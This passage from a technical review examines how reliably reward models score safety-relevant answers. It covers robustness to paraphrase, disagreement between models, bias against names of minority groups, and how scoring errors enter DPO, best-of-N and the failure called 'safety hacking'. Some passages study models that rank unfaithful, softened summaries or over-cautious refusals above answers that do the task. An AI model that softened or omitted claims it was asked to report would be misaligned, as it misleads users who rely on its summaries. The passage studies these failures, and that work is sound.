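| Standard | 84.6 | 75.3 | 9.2 | 11.8 |
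| Data augmentation | 79.8 | 72.6 | 7.2 | 2.4 |
| Paraphrase penalty | 78.9 | 73.1 | 5.8 | 3.9 |

The penalty reduced the average safety drop from 9.2 to 5.8 points, but mostly by lowering accuracy on the original pairs. Compared with the standard model, the penalised one would make about 57 more errors per 1,000 original safety pairs and 22 more per 1,000 transformed pairs. The standard model is therefore generally the better choice for safety, even though its accuracy falls further when the wording changes. A small drop means little by itself, since a reward model that ranked answers at random would show no drop.

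Paraphrases may be an exception. Subtracting each model's paraphrase drop from its original accuracy gives an accuracy on paraphrases of roughly 73% for the standard model, 75% for the penalised model and 77% for the model trained with data augmentation. But the same language model wrote the training and test paraphrases, so the two retrained models may have adapted to its phrasing.

The penalty worked better outside safety. Accuracy on transformed items rose from 78.3% to 82.6% for ordinary chat and from 65.9% to 69.1% for reasoning. Wu and colleagues suggest that the penalty helped less on safety because HelpSteer2 has no dedicated safety examples. That can be only part of the reason, because they say it has no dedicated coding or arithmetic examples either, yet reasoning improved.

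The strength of the penalty may also have contributed. With α = 10, a half-point gap between paraphrases is penalized ten times as heavily as a half-point error in the rating. A reward model can reduce that penalty by becoming less sensitive to all wording, including wording that separates a refusal from a harmful answer. Accuracy on the original items fell in all four categories. A developer could try a weaker penalty and include safety pairs in the training data, but Wu and colleagues did not report safety results for either change.

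They also used the reward models to pick the best of 64 answers, and used Llama-3-70B-Instruct to judge which picks people would prefer. It chose the penalised model's picks over the standard model's in up to 59% of cases. This measures general quality, so it does not make up for the lower safety accuracy.

### Did the paraphrases keep their meaning?

The large safety drop from paraphrasing could be partly an artefact of the model that wrote the paraphrases. Wu and colleagues asked Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a safety-trained chat model, to restate harmful answers. If it toned one down or declined, the pair no longer had a clearly worse answer. They firmly instructed it to preserve the meaning and found the results reasonable in small manual checks, but they acknowledge that they had no strict guarantee that the meaning was preserved.

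Evidence suggests that such models do change sensitive text. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked language models to summarise documents that made either a true claim or a conflicting false one. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which is closely related to the paraphrasing model, faithfully reported claims it disagreed with only 69.6% of the time, 26.1 percentage points less often than claims it agreed with. Models usually did better when told to copy the conclusion almost word for word, and paraphrasing probably falls between summarising and copying.

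A rough calculation suggests that this was not the main cause. If paraphrasing left the model guessing on some pairs, its accuracy on those pairs would fall from 84.6% to 50%, so about a third of all pairs would have to be affected to produce a drop of 11.8 points. The other two models' accuracy would then have dropped sharply too, but it fell by only 2.4 and 3.9 points.

A more likely explanation is that the standard model relied on familiar phrases. Many refusals use the same few words, such as "Sorry, but I can't assist with that", and a paraphrase removes them. That would also explain why paraphrasing hurt the model's performance more on safety than on chat or reasoning, where correct answers have no standard opening.

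### Measuring a loss of confidence

Ranking accuracy ignores the size of the gap between two scores, so it can stay the same even when a reward model comes much closer to a mistake. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures confidence, the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives to the better answer. A correct ranking with a gap of 2 points between the scores has a confidence of 0.88, while one with a gap of 0.5 has a confidence of 0.62.

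For each preference pair, the drop in confidence is the confidence before a change minus the confidence after it. The effect size is the average drop divided by the standard deviation of the drops, so it is large when confidence falls by similar amounts across many pairs.

A permutation test then estimates whether the fall could be due to chance. If the change had no systematic effect, a fall of 0.20 on some pair would be as likely as a rise of 0.20. The test therefore flips the signs of the differences at random many times, and counts how often the result looks at least as bad as the real one. With B rounds of flipping and c such results, the p-value is

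p = (c + 1) / (B + 1)

Three pairs are too few to establish that rewording lowers confidence, even when the effect size looks serious. If confidence falls by 0.20 and 0.05 in two pairs and rises by 0.02 in the third, the effect size is about 0.68. But two of the eight ways to assign signs to these differences give a total drop at least as large as the observed one, so a drop at least this large would happen by chance a quarter of the time.

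Zang and colleagues judge a reward model unsuitable for a kind of text only if the fall is statistically significant and the effect size exceeds a margin that the user chooses. They tested 26 reward models with ten changes, making 260 tests on each dataset. At the usual 5% threshold, about 13 of these would be false alarms even if no model had a problem. *Reward Auditor* includes an adjusted threshold to limit the share of false alarms.

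Confidence depends on each reward model's scale. Halving a gap of 20 points leaves confidence at almost exactly 1, while halving a gap of 2 points lowers it from 0.88 to 0.73. Dividing by the standard deviation only partly corrects for this, so comparing models is less reliable than comparing changes for one model.

Zang and colleagues also tested whether effect size predicts the results of training with a reward model. With each of ten reward models, they trained one policy model on clean text and another on altered text. The higher the reward model's effect size, the worse the altered-text policy did against the clean-text one, with a rank correlation of -0.88. The change in ranking accuracy had no significant relationship with this outcome. They deliberately picked five low-risk and five high-risk reward models, which makes a strong correlation easier to find, and the experiment covered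 general chat, not safety.

### Safety on RM-Bench and RewardBench 2

Five of the ten changes affect the prompt: extra emphasis marks, spaced punctuation, a random username, a random web link and typos. The other five rewrite both answers with synonyms, at greater length, in Markdown, in another language, or in another language with added length and Markdown.

The main test data came from RM-Bench, which has sections on chat, mathematics, code and safety. Half of the safety section contains requests a model should accept, and the other half contains requests it should refuse. The reward models were fairly stable on mathematics and code but much less so on chat and both halves of safety. FsfairX, for example, was very stable on code but unstable on safety.

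Models that lost confidence when the prompt changed also tended to lose it when the answers changed. The rank correlation was 0.90 in the half with requests to refuse and 0.65 in the half with requests to accept. Typos and stray links are easier to add than translations and rewrites, so a developer could use them first to screen out fragile reward models.

Zang and colleagues then ran the same reward models on the Safety section of RewardBench 2. More of them lost confidence significantly than on RM-Bench, and the effect sizes were larger. The gap was widest for models such as Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and the 20B version of Internlm2, whose total risk was several times higher than on RM-Bench. These results appear in charts, without exact figures.

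Zang and colleagues attribute the difference to more nuanced and adversarial scenarios in RewardBench 2. This is hard to reconcile with the accuracy results, since leading open reward models get about 96% of its original Safety items right. The items may be easy in their original form and still show a large drop in confidence, because a pair that starts at 0.97 can fall further than one that starts at 0.55.

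The two benchmarks also detect different faults. In RewardBench 2's Safety section, the correct answer never complies, so a fall in confidence means a weaker preference for noncompliance. If translation made a reward model favour refusals more strongly, its confidence would rise on RewardBench 2 and the problem would go unnoticed. On RM-Bench, its confidence would fall in the half where the request should be accepted, showing that it had become too cautious. A developer needs both requests that should be refused and requests that should be accepted to tell whether a change shifts scores towards refusal or compliance.

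### Biases towards length and layout

Reward models can be biased towards length as well as layout. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* that ordinary training does nothing to separate these features from the qualities that make an answer better.

Making the same change to both answers is a poor way to detect bias toward length or layout, because any bonus goes to both and cancels out. On RM-Bench's chat section, making both answers longer significantly lowered the confidence of only four of the 26 reward models, and putting both into Markdown lowered it for nine. Substituting synonyms lowered it for 20, and translation lowered it for 22.

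None of the ten changes significantly lowered SkyworkGemma's confidence on the chat section, but this good result can be misleading. The model scored below chance in RM-Bench's hard setting, which means it usually chose the worse answer when that answer had the richer style. That weakness matters more in best-of-N, because a language model's answers to one prompt can differ greatly in length and layout.

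Srivastava and colleagues propose a training method, Crome, that addresses both sides of the problem. A language model first lists the qualities that should matter, such as factual accuracy, and then rewrites existing answers to improve or worsen one of them. The reward model learns to score the better version higher.

Crome also pairs two existing answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. For example, a long and a short answer about vitamins might appear under a question about replacing a car tyre. Neither answers the question, so the longer one should not score higher. Training on the tie teaches the reward model to score them similarly. The developer does not need to know in advance whether the bias concerns length, layout or something else.

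Srivastava and colleagues report that Crome improved safety accuracy on RewardBench by up to 13.2% over standard methods and was more robust on reWordBench, but the paraphrase penalty lowered safety accuracy. The two studies used different training set-ups, so this does not prove that Crome is the better method. However, Crome's extra pairs train the reward model to detect real differences in quality, while the paraphrase penalty only trains it to ignore differences.

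### When the meaning does change

A reward model should also respond when a change in wording alters the meaning. Zahraei and colleagues tested this on the Allen Institute for AI's open Tulu 3 reward model, using the documents from their summarisation study. A faithful summary reports what the document claims, and may add a separate note that the claim is false. An unfaithful one softens, corrects or reverses the claim. Refusals to summarise the claim also count as unfaithful.

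The reward model preferred the faithful response in 97.4% of pairs on subjective topics such as politics and history, but in only 78.6% of pairs on safety topics, which included health misinformation and social bias.

Such a preference could come from ordinary safety labels. An annotator asked which answer is less harmful may well prefer a summary that leaves out a false medical claim. But someone who asked what the document says would be misinformed, and a doctor or lawyer relying on the summary might never learn of the omission. The score would be defensible as a measure of harmlessness but not of whether the summary did its job.

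Zahraei and colleagues report a conflicting result when the responses were paired a second way, so the 78.6% figure is less certain than it looks. The measured preference evidently depends on which faithful and unfaithful responses the reward model compares. A developer who needs accurate summaries of sensitive documents should therefore test a reward model on responses from the language model they plan to use, and have people check which are faithful.

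## How much reward models disagree on the same answers

The tests described so far compare a reward model's ranking with a label, a written rule or the same model's ranking of reworded text. Developers can also compare two reward models directly, which needs no labels and so works on any set of answers. Replacing one reward model with another can change which answers a policy model learns from, even if both reward models are equally accurate. In the medical data that Li and colleagues filtered, swapping the reward model replaced about half of the selected examples.

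### Measures of agreement

The pairwise disagreement rate is the share of answer pairs that two reward models rank in opposite orders. Kendall's tau expresses the same information on a scale from -1 to 1. If d is the disagreement rate and there are no ties,

tau = 1 - 2d

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated rankings and -1 for reversed rankings. Top-answer agreement is the share of prompts for which both reward models give their highest score to the same answer. With N answers per prompt, the models would agree by chance one time in N.

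Tau and agreement on the best-of-N choice can give conflicting results. Suppose one reward model ranks four answers A, B, C, D and another ranks them B, A, C, D. Only one of the six pairs is reversed, so tau is 0.67, but the two models would choose different answers in best-of-N. A third model that ranks them A, D, C, B reverses three pairs relative to the first, so their tau is 0, but both would choose A.

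All three measures ignore the size of the scores, because each reward model has its own scale. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) show how far these scales diverge. They gave ten open reward models the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. Tokens are the units of text that language models process, including words, word fragments, emoji and bits of code. Llama 3 has about 128,000 of them and Gemma about 256,000. The table gives the average score and the standard deviation (the square root of the published variance) for six of the models.

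| Reward model | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| SkyworkGemma (27B), first release | -30.42 | 3.46 |
| SkyworkGemma (27B), v0.2 | -9.27 | 1.01 |
| SkyworkLlama (8B), v0.2 | -18.70 | 2.39 |
| QRM (8B) | 16.61 | 3.09 |
| URM (8B) | -0.14 | 0.18 |
| ArmoRM (8B) | 0.03 | below 0.032 |

A one-point gap is more than five standard deviations for URM but less than a third of a standard deviation for the first SkyworkGemma. Even two releases of the same model differ by 21 points on average.

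### Why similar accuracy does not imply agreement

*Helpful or Safe?* (2026) tested reward models on 500 random pairs from UltraFeedback, the general-purpose dataset labelled by GPT-4. Skywork-Reward-V2-8B matched the labels on 73.0% of the pairs and ArmoRM on 74.6%. These figures alone don't show how often the two models agree with each other.

Two reward models agree on a pair when both are right or both are wrong. If these two never made the same mistake, they would disagree on 27.0% + 25.4% = 52.4% of pairs and agree on only 47.6%. If every pair that ArmoRM got wrong was also one that Skywork got wrong, they would agree on 98.4%. If their errors were independent, they would agree on

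0.730 × 0.746 + 0.270 × 0.254 ≈ 0.613

or about 61%. In general, two reward models with accuracies a and b agree on a share of pairs between |a + b - 1| and 1 - |a - b|. The range is narrow only if at least one accuracy is close to 0% or 100%.

In results published by Lambert and colleagues, ArmoRM ranked all 154 pairs correctly on the XSTest questions that a model should refuse, and the PKU cost model ranked all but one correctly, so they agreed on 99.4%. On Anthropic's harmlessness pairs, the same two models scored 58.8% and 67.8%, and the formula shows only that they agreed on between 26.6% and 91.0% of pairs. Reward models that are interchangeable for separating a refusal from a harmful answer may therefore rank two imperfect answers quite differently, and readers can't tell from accuracy tables whether they do.

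### Random variation in training

Training starts from random weights, so repeating it on the same data can produce a different reward model. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) uses ten reward models to measure this variation, as a step towards a training method that accounts for it. The data combine eight public preference datasets, including HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF.

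The ten models share one internal representation of the text and differ only in how they weigh it. Banerjee and colleagues first trained one reward model built on Gemma-2B-it, a small chat model from Google. They then froze everything except the final layer, or head, which turns 2,048 internal values into a score. They added nine more heads and trained all ten on the same data.

Banerjee and colleagues calculated the variance of the ten scores given to each chosen answer in four sections of RewardBench. The median variance was above 3.81 in every section, including Safety, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2 points. Scores varied widely even for a plain, correct answer about who created Superman.

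Banerjee and colleagues do not report how far apart the heads score different answers, so it is hard to tell whether 2 points is a lot. On the one-word test, 2 points would be 11 times URM's standard deviation but less than SkyworkLlama's. Part of the variance could also be harmless, because a constant shift in one head's scores would raise it without changing any rankings.

Banerjee and colleagues checked for this by measuring the variance of the gap between the chosen and rejected answers' scores, which such a shift would not affect. This variance was also substantial, and they conclude that the heads have learned different preferences. But it could also arise because some heads spread their scores more widely than others. For example, if three heads give a pair gaps of 2, 4 and 6 points, the variance is 4, and all three rank the chosen answer higher. Gaps of -1, 1 and 3 have the same variance,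 but one head ranks the rejected answer higher. The experiment does not include a direct measure of disagreement, which would be the share of safety pairs that the heads rank differently.

Much of the variance could also be left over from the heads' random starting weights rather than reflect what they learned. Fitting a single layer with the usual pairwise loss is a convex problem, so there are no separate local solutions for different runs to settle into. With enough training, the ten heads should converge, at least on answers like those in the training data. But they had only 2,060 steps at a learning rate of at most 0.00001. Common optimisers move each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so each weight would have moved by about 0.02 at most. Random starting weights in a layer of this width are often about that size.

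Reward models from ten fully separate training runs might disagree more, because their internal representations could also differ. They might instead disagree less, because longer training would remove the effects of the random start. The experiment shows that a single score can depend partly on chance, but it doesn't measure how often a second training run would reverse a safety ranking.

### Differences between released models

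Publicly released reward models differ in training data, methods and starting models, as well as by chance. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared UltraRM-13B with two Skywork models on all three measures. Qwen3-8B, a general language model, wrote ten answers to each of 300 prompts from HH-RLHF, and each reward model ranked all ten, making 45 pairs per prompt. The tau values in the table can be calculated from the disagreement rate.

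| Compared with UltraRM-13B | Pairwise disagreement | Kendall's tau | Same top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkyworkLlama (8B), first release | 31.0% | 0.38 | 35.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 40.3% | 0.19 | 19.7% |
| Chance | 50% | 0 | 10% |

A developer using best-of-10 who replaced UltraRM with the newer Skywork model would get a different answer for about four prompts in five. The two Skywork models also rank at least 9.3% of the pairs in opposite orders, because their rates of disagreement with UltraRM differ by 9.3 percentage points.

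These rates probably overstate the practical difference between the models. One language model wrote all ten answers, so many were presumably similar in quality, and choosing the second-best instead of the best makes little difference. The rates could overstate or understate disagreement on safety, because HH-RLHF mixes ordinary questions with attempts to provoke harmful answers, and Wang and colleagues do not separate the two. UltraRM usually scored the harmful answer above the refusal on RewardBench's dangerous prompts, so it may disagree with the Skywork models more often on harmful requests, where the choice matters most.

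The one-word test shows more extreme disagreement. All ten reward models had positively correlated rankings, but Christian and colleagues found large differences even between models from the same developer. GRM-Gemma2-2B gave its highest scores to words such as "love" and "wonder", and its lowest to slurs and words about violence. GRM-Llama3.2-3B ranked "freedom" highest and gave most of its lowest scores to fragments of computer code. Christian and colleagues interpret the Gemma model's low scores as a trace of harmlessness training and the Llama model's as a trace of helpfulness training.

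Both models also gave very low scores to names for minority groups. GRM-Llama3.2-3B gave "homosexuals" its second-lowest score of any token, below "jihadists". GRM-Gemma2-2B scored "blacks" among its lowest tokens, close to "killers" and "massacres". Christian and colleagues suggest that these groups appear unusually often in training answers that annotators rejected as unsafe, so the reward models learned to penalise the names themselves. Hate-speech detectors are known to make a similar mistake.

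If this penalty carries over to full answers, a developer who filters training data by keeping the highest-scoring examples would lose harmless text about these groups, such as an answer about the history of gay rights. The test does not establish that it carries over, because the name of a group is a strange answer to a question about the greatest thing ever, and few training answers are one word long. A developer who treats agreement between reward models as a sign of accuracy would miss this fault, because both GRM models give these words low scores.

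### Does the starting model matter?

A reward model starts out as a language model, so it could inherit preferences that nobody put into the preference data. To look for this, Christian and colleagues tested what predicts how similarly two reward models rank tokens. A shared starting model, a shared developer and a similar number of parameters each predicted more similar rankings when tested alone.

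When Christian and colleagues tested all the features together, closeness on the RewardBench leaderboard was by far the strongest predictor. The best-fitting combination used leaderboard closeness (with a coefficient of 0.69) and the starting model (0.05), and it explained 80% of the variation. Christian and colleagues conclude that reward models inherit some of their biases from the starting model.

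The evidence for this is weak. The coefficient for the starting model is small, and its effect was not statistically significant at the usual threshold in the test with all four features. Models with similar leaderboard ranks also often had the same origins. The models ranked 2nd, 3rd and 5th all started from Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters, and those ranked 10th, 11th and 12th all started from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. QRM and URM, ranked 11th and 12th, were also built from an earlier release of the Skywork model that ranked 10th. With only ten models, a regression can hardly separate the effect of rank from that of model family.

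Most of the reward models also scored common English words higher than rare ones. For some, the effect remained after Christian and colleagues allowed for common words being more positive. Word frequency should not affect a judgment of helpfulness or harm, but it matters a great deal in predicting the next word, so the bias may be left over from the reward models' earlier training as language models. A cleaner test would be to train reward models from several different starting models on identical preference data, then compare how they rank sensitive answers.

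### Disagreement about what to judge

Two reward models can also rank a pair differently because they learned to judge different qualities. *Helpful or Safe?* includes a third scorer, ArmoRM, for the same 500 UltraFeedback pairs. ArmoRM rates several attributes separately, including safety, which it learned from BeaverTails, and then combines the ratings into one score. Used alone, the safety rating matched the UltraFeedback labels on 45.2% of pairs, slightly but significantly below chance (p = 0.033).

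The 45.2% measures agreement with UltraFeedback's labels, which do not record safety, so the low figure does not show that the reward model is useless. The version of the dataset that developers commonly use for DPO labels one answer as chosen and one as rejected, based on GPT-4's ratings of other qualities. Suppose a user asks how to get a raccoon out of the attic. One answer explains how to trap it, and the other recommends calling a professional. The trapping instructions may reasonably be labelled as chosen because they do what the user asked, while the other answer reasonably gets the higher safety rating because raccoons bite.

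Two of the three scorers that *Helpful or Safe?* presents as independent are parts of ArmoRM. ArmoRM's combined score matched the labels on 373 of the 500 pairs and its safety rating matched them on 226, so the two must have ranked at least 147 pairs in opposite orders. This contrast is more informative than one between independent scorers because both scores use the same network and internal representation of the text, so the main difference is what each one rates.

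The safety rating could match the label on just 45.2% of pairs even if helpfulness and safety conflict in only a minority of them. Many UltraFeedback questions are harmless, and when both answers are safe, there is little difference in safety to rate. If the rating were random on most pairs and opposed the label on the rest, it would need to oppose the label on only 9.6% of pairs, or about 48 of the 500, to produce this result. The rating might also reflect a crude preference unrelated to harm, such as one for shorter answers. Asking people which answer in each pair is safer would show whether the rating was right when it contradicted the label.

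Disagreement is much greater when requests are dangerous. On XSTest's 154 should-refuse pairs, the PKU cost model ranked 153 correctly and its helpfulness counterpart only 24, so they must have disagreed on at least 129 pairs, or 84%.

More training can change the standard a single reward model applies. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of a small reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant. The earlier version was trained on general data about summaries, web answers and instructions, and the later one was also trained on HH-RLHF. The researchers ran both versions on all 160,800 HH-RLHF pairs and had GPT-4 Turbo record whether each text had features such as harmlessness or eloquence.

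The later version agreed with the human labels on 74% of pairs, up from 57%. It corrected the earlier version's ranking on 26% of pairs but got another 8% wrong that the earlier version had ranked correctly, so the two disagreed on 34%. In a regression that held other features constant, the earlier version scored harmless text 0.85 points lower than harmful text, while the later version scored it 2.09 points higher. Both versions' scores spanned roughly 14 points, so the difference reflects a change in what the model rewards, not just a change of scale. The score advantage for eloquent text fell from 1.40 to 0.81 points.

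### Answers that divide people

The human labels can also be doubtful. The later OpenAssistant model disagreed with them on 26% of pairs, even though it had been trained on them. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that both versions of the model ranked correctly, but on only 34% of the pairs that both got wrong, which made up 18% of the dataset.

Revel and colleagues conclude that noisy or ambiguous labels are partly responsible. This is plausible given how little guidance Anthropic's crowdworkers had, but GPT-4 Turbo is not a neutral judge. It may share biases with the reward model that the crowdworkers did not have, such as favoring polite answers. Revel and colleagues also give an inconsistent description of how GPT-4 Turbo chose when one answer was more helpful and the other more harmless, and values are most likely to conflict in those pairs.

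A single preference label doesn't record how many annotators agreed with it. If 20 of 25 annotators prefer answer A, the Bradley-Terry formula implies a score gap of ln(20/5), or about 1.39 points. If 13 of 25 prefer it, the gap is ln(13/12), or about 0.08. Two reward models that give this second pair gaps of 0.1 and -0.1 disagree about the order, but both are close to the implied gap. The pairwise rate counts this as a full disagreement, which makes the models seem further apart than they are. A reward model that gave the same pair a gap of 3 would be further off, even if it put the answers in the majority's order.

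In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 31,250 judgments of answers to 50 open-ended questions that people had put to a chatbot. For each question, annotators rated 15 answers from 1 to 5 and compared ten pairs of answers. Each answer and each pair received 25 independent judgments. Annotators often disagreed about which answer was better.

Jiang and colleagues then compared the average human judgments with the scores from six highly ranked reward models. The correlation was clearly lower for answers that annotators disagreed on most and for answers of similar quality. The researchers argue that reward models wrongly score answers by a single standard of quality and exaggerate the differences between answers that people like about equally. A policy model trained on these scores would then learn to favour one of several equally good answers.

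Part of the drop in correlation is a statistical effect. When annotators' ratings of an answer are spread across the whole scale from 1 to 5, their average is usually close to 3, so the most disputed answers tend to have similar averages. This narrow range lowers the correlation even if the reward models judge these answers as well as the others. A fairer test would compare disputed and undisputed answers with the same spread of average ratings.

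Jiang and colleagues also used only non-toxic questions, so their results do not show how reward models treat disputed questions of harm. People disagree about those questions too, as the BeaverTails annotators did. Collecting twenty-five judgments per pair on a safety dataset would let researchers check whether reward models disagree mainly where people do.

### Separating errors from differences in values

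When two reward models rank a sensitive pair of answers in opposite orders, a developer can first retrain one of them from a different random seed to help test whether its ranking is stable. If the ranking flips, the original preference was too weak to rely on. If it holds, it is unlikely to be due to chance in training, but it could still come from a fault in the training data, as the low scores for minority groups suggest.

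The next step is to ask several people a specific question about the pair, such as which answer would do more harm if someone followed it. Asking which answer is better would leave each person to decide how much safety counts. If nearly everyone agrees, a reward model that ranks the answers the other way is wrong about harm. It may still rank them correctly by helpfulness, in which case the mistake is using it to judge safety. If people still disagree, the reward models' disagreement may reflect a real difference in values. More accurate training would not remove that difference, and the developer has to decide which standard the product should follow.

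Averaging reward models reduces random error, but it doesn't settle disagreements about which qualities matter most in an answer. If ten reward models make independent random errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the error in their average has a standard deviation of about 0.63. But suppose a helpfulness model scores a detailed answer 1 point above a cautious one, while a safety model scores the cautious answer 1.5 points higher on a comparable scale. With equal weights, the cautious answer scores 0.25 points higher overall. With 70% of the weight on helpfulness, the detailed answer leads by the same margin. The developer's choice of weights therefore decides which answer the policy model learns from, even though neither reward model has made an error.

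## What scoring errors do to models trained with reward models

The harm a wrong score causes depends on whether a developer uses it to filter training data, label pairs for DPO, pick one of several answers or run reinforcement learning.

A single model can make safety errors in both directions. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes a cost model that responds more to alarming keywords than to an answer's meaning, so it can flag a safe answer that contains sensitive words and pass a harmful one that avoids them.

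### Two errors in four uses

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to read a former partner's email. The policy model is equally likely to write a proper refusal, harmful instructions or a vague, unhelpful answer. The table gives sensible scores for the three answers, then the scores with each error.

| Answer | Sensible scores | Harmful answer scored too high | Refusal scored too low |
|---|---|---|---|
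| Refusal | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Harmful instructions | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Vague answer | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If a developer filters training data by keeping every answer that scores 3 or more, only the refusal should remain. If the harmful answer scores too high, it also enters the training set. If the refusal scores too low, the filter removes all three answers, so nothing harmful gets in, but the policy model loses an example of a good refusal. That loss can matter too, as it did when Li and colleagues deleted the disclaimers from the Singapore dataset.

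In DPO, the developer pairs the refusal with the harmful instructions, and either error flips the label. The harmful instructions become "chosen" and the refusal "rejected". The loss for a pair is

loss = -log σ(β [log(π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)) - log(π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x))])

where y_c is the chosen answer, y_r is the rejected one and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(-z)). *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) describes β as controlling the strength of the preference signal. Training begins with the policy model identical to the reference model, so σ is 0.5 for every pair. A flipped pair therefore pushes as hard in the wrong direction as a correct pair pushes in the right one.

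A few scattered flipped labels weaken what the model learns but don't reverse it. Suppose refusal is the correct choice in 100 similar pairs, and ten have flipped labels. Each pair pushes the model toward its label with a strength proportional to one minus the probability the model already gives that label. Once the model gives refusal a probability of 0.9, the 90 correct pairs push toward refusal with a combined strength of 90 × 0.1 = 9, and the ten flipped pairs push the other way with 10 × 0.9 = 9, so learning stops while the model still favors refusal. But if the flipped pairs share a feature, such as a role-play setting, the model can learn to comply whenever that feature appears.

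Best-of-N sampling picks the harmful answer if the reward model scores it 5. If the reward model instead scores the refusal 0, best-of-N picks the vague answer, which is unhelpful but harmless. It would then pick the harmful answer only if the policy model had not written a vague one.

Reinforcement learning makes answers that score above the policy model's average more likely and those below it less likely. When the reward model scores the harmful answer too high, the average is 3.67. The refusal scores 0.33 above that and the harmful answer 1.33 above, so training reinforces both, but the harmful answer four times as strongly. When the reward model scores the refusal too low, the average is 1. Training then makes the refusal less likely and the vague answer more likely, and initially leaves the harmful answer's probability unchanged.

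### Rare errors in best-of-N

Generating more answers gives a reward model more chances to find a good one, but also more chances to make a mistake. Suppose 1% of a policy model's answers to some prompt are harmful ones that the reward model scores above every safe answer. Best-of-N returns one of them whenever at least one turns up in the sample. If the answers are independent, the chance of that is

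1 - 0.99^N

This is 1% at N = 1, 14.9% at N = 16 and 47.4% at N = 64.

The same reward model could rank about 98% of pairs correctly on a test and still return a harmful answer almost half the time. If the overrated answers were its only source of error, it would misrank only pairs of one overrated answer and one safe answer. Those make up 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 2%, of random pairs of the policy model's answers.

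A reward model that scores refusals too low can have the same effect. Suppose a policy model refuses a dangerous request 95% of the time and complies otherwise, and the reward model scores every compliant answer above every refusal. The chance of returning a harmful answer rises from 5% with one sample to 56% when the reward model picks the best of 16. UltraRM tended to score compliant answers above refusals on RewardBench's dangerous prompts.

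When the reward model ranks answers correctly, best-of-N makes the output much safer. If 10% of answers are harmful and the reward model always scores safe answers above harmful ones, best-of-4 returns a harmful answer only when all four are harmful, which happens once in 10,000 tries.

### A safety filter before the ranking

One precaution is to remove unsafe answers before the reward model ranks the rest. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, studied what happens when this filter also makes mistakes. A language model writes N answers, a safety model rejects those it classifies as unsafe, and a reward model picks the highest-scoring answer that remains. They call it "safety hacking" when the returned answer passed the filter but is actually unsafe, which can happen without anyone attacking the system.

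The failure has two stages. The filter first lets some unsafe answers through, which Wachi and colleagues call contamination. The reward model may then score those answers higher than the safe ones, which they call amplification. Their main result is that amplification depends on the highest scores in each group, not on either model's average accuracy.

For any score t, let a be the probability that a sampled answer is safe, passes the filter and scores above t. Let b be the same probability for an unsafe answer. The chance of returning an unsafe answer is at least

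(1 - a)^N - (1 - a - b)^N

This is the probability that no safe answer scores above t and at least one unsafe answer does. If b is 1% and no safe answer ever scores above t, the formula reduces to 1 - 0.99^N, as in the earlier example, which gives 63% at N = 100 and 99% at N = 500. If safe answers also scored above t 1% of the time, the formula would guarantee only 23% at N = 100.

If unsafe answers reach the top scores often enough compared with safe ones, the chance of returning an unsafe answer approaches 100% as the number of samples, N, grows. This can happen even when the filter rarely makes mistakes. Wachi and colleagues construct a case with two possible answers, in which the unsafe one passes the filter and gets the higher score. If the language model wrote the unsafe answer once in 1,000 tries, drawing about 3,000 samples would return it 95% of the time.

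They first illustrated this with a simulation in which 39% of answers were safe and passed the filter, 1% were unsafe and passed, and the filter correctly rejected the other 60%. True quality was 0.8 for the safe answers and 0.2 for the unsafe ones that passed. The reward model's errors had a standard deviation of 0.2 on safe answers and 1.0 on these unsafe ones, so an unsafe answer occasionally got a very high score. The share of returned answers that were unsafe rose from 2.3% at N = 1 to 99.96% at N = 8,192, while average true quality fell from 0.786 to 0.200. Picking at random from the answers that passed the filter caused no such rise.

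Picking the answer that a reward model scores highest can lead to overoptimization. Having more answers to choose from raises the winning score, but beyond some point the extra points come from the reward model's errors, and the true quality of the chosen answer falls.

The effect was much smaller with real language models. Wachi and colleagues collected 714 harmful prompts from public safety benchmarks and generated 256 answers to each with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They filtered the answers with Llama Guard 3, Meta's open safety classifier, and ranked the rest with one of two open reward models. These were Beaver, a helpfulness model from the Peking University group behind BeaverTails, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. A separate classifier from the HarmBench benchmark labeled the returned answers as safe or unsafe.

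The table shows the percentage of returned answers that were unsafe. The last two columns break down the result at N = 256 by cause, but don't add up to it exactly because of rounding.

| Reward model | N = 1 | N = 256 | No safe answer passed the filter | An unsafe answer outscored the safe ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 9.1 | 13.4 | 1.6 | 11.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 9.1 | 6.8 | 1.6 | 5.3 |

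Both rows used the same candidates, filter decisions and safety labels, so the difference at N = 256 comes entirely from how the reward models ranked the answers. Ranking with Beaver made the output less safe than a random choice, while ranking with Skywork made it safer. With Beaver, the reward model's own scores rose as N grew, but a rating by the language model gpt-5-mini that took safety into account fell.

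The result fits the two models' safety benchmark scores, which were poor for the Peking University group's helpfulness model and very good for this Skywork model. But two reward models are too few to show that a benchmark can predict which one to trust. Even the better model returned an unsafe answer about once in 15 tries, on prompts all chosen to be harmful.

The remedy that Wachi and colleagues propose is to stop always taking the top answer. Their method, constrained pessimistic sampling, picks at random from the answers that pass the filter and gives higher-scoring ones a better chance. It first limits the scores to a fixed range. The weight on an answer with score r is then

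max(0, (r - λ) / β)

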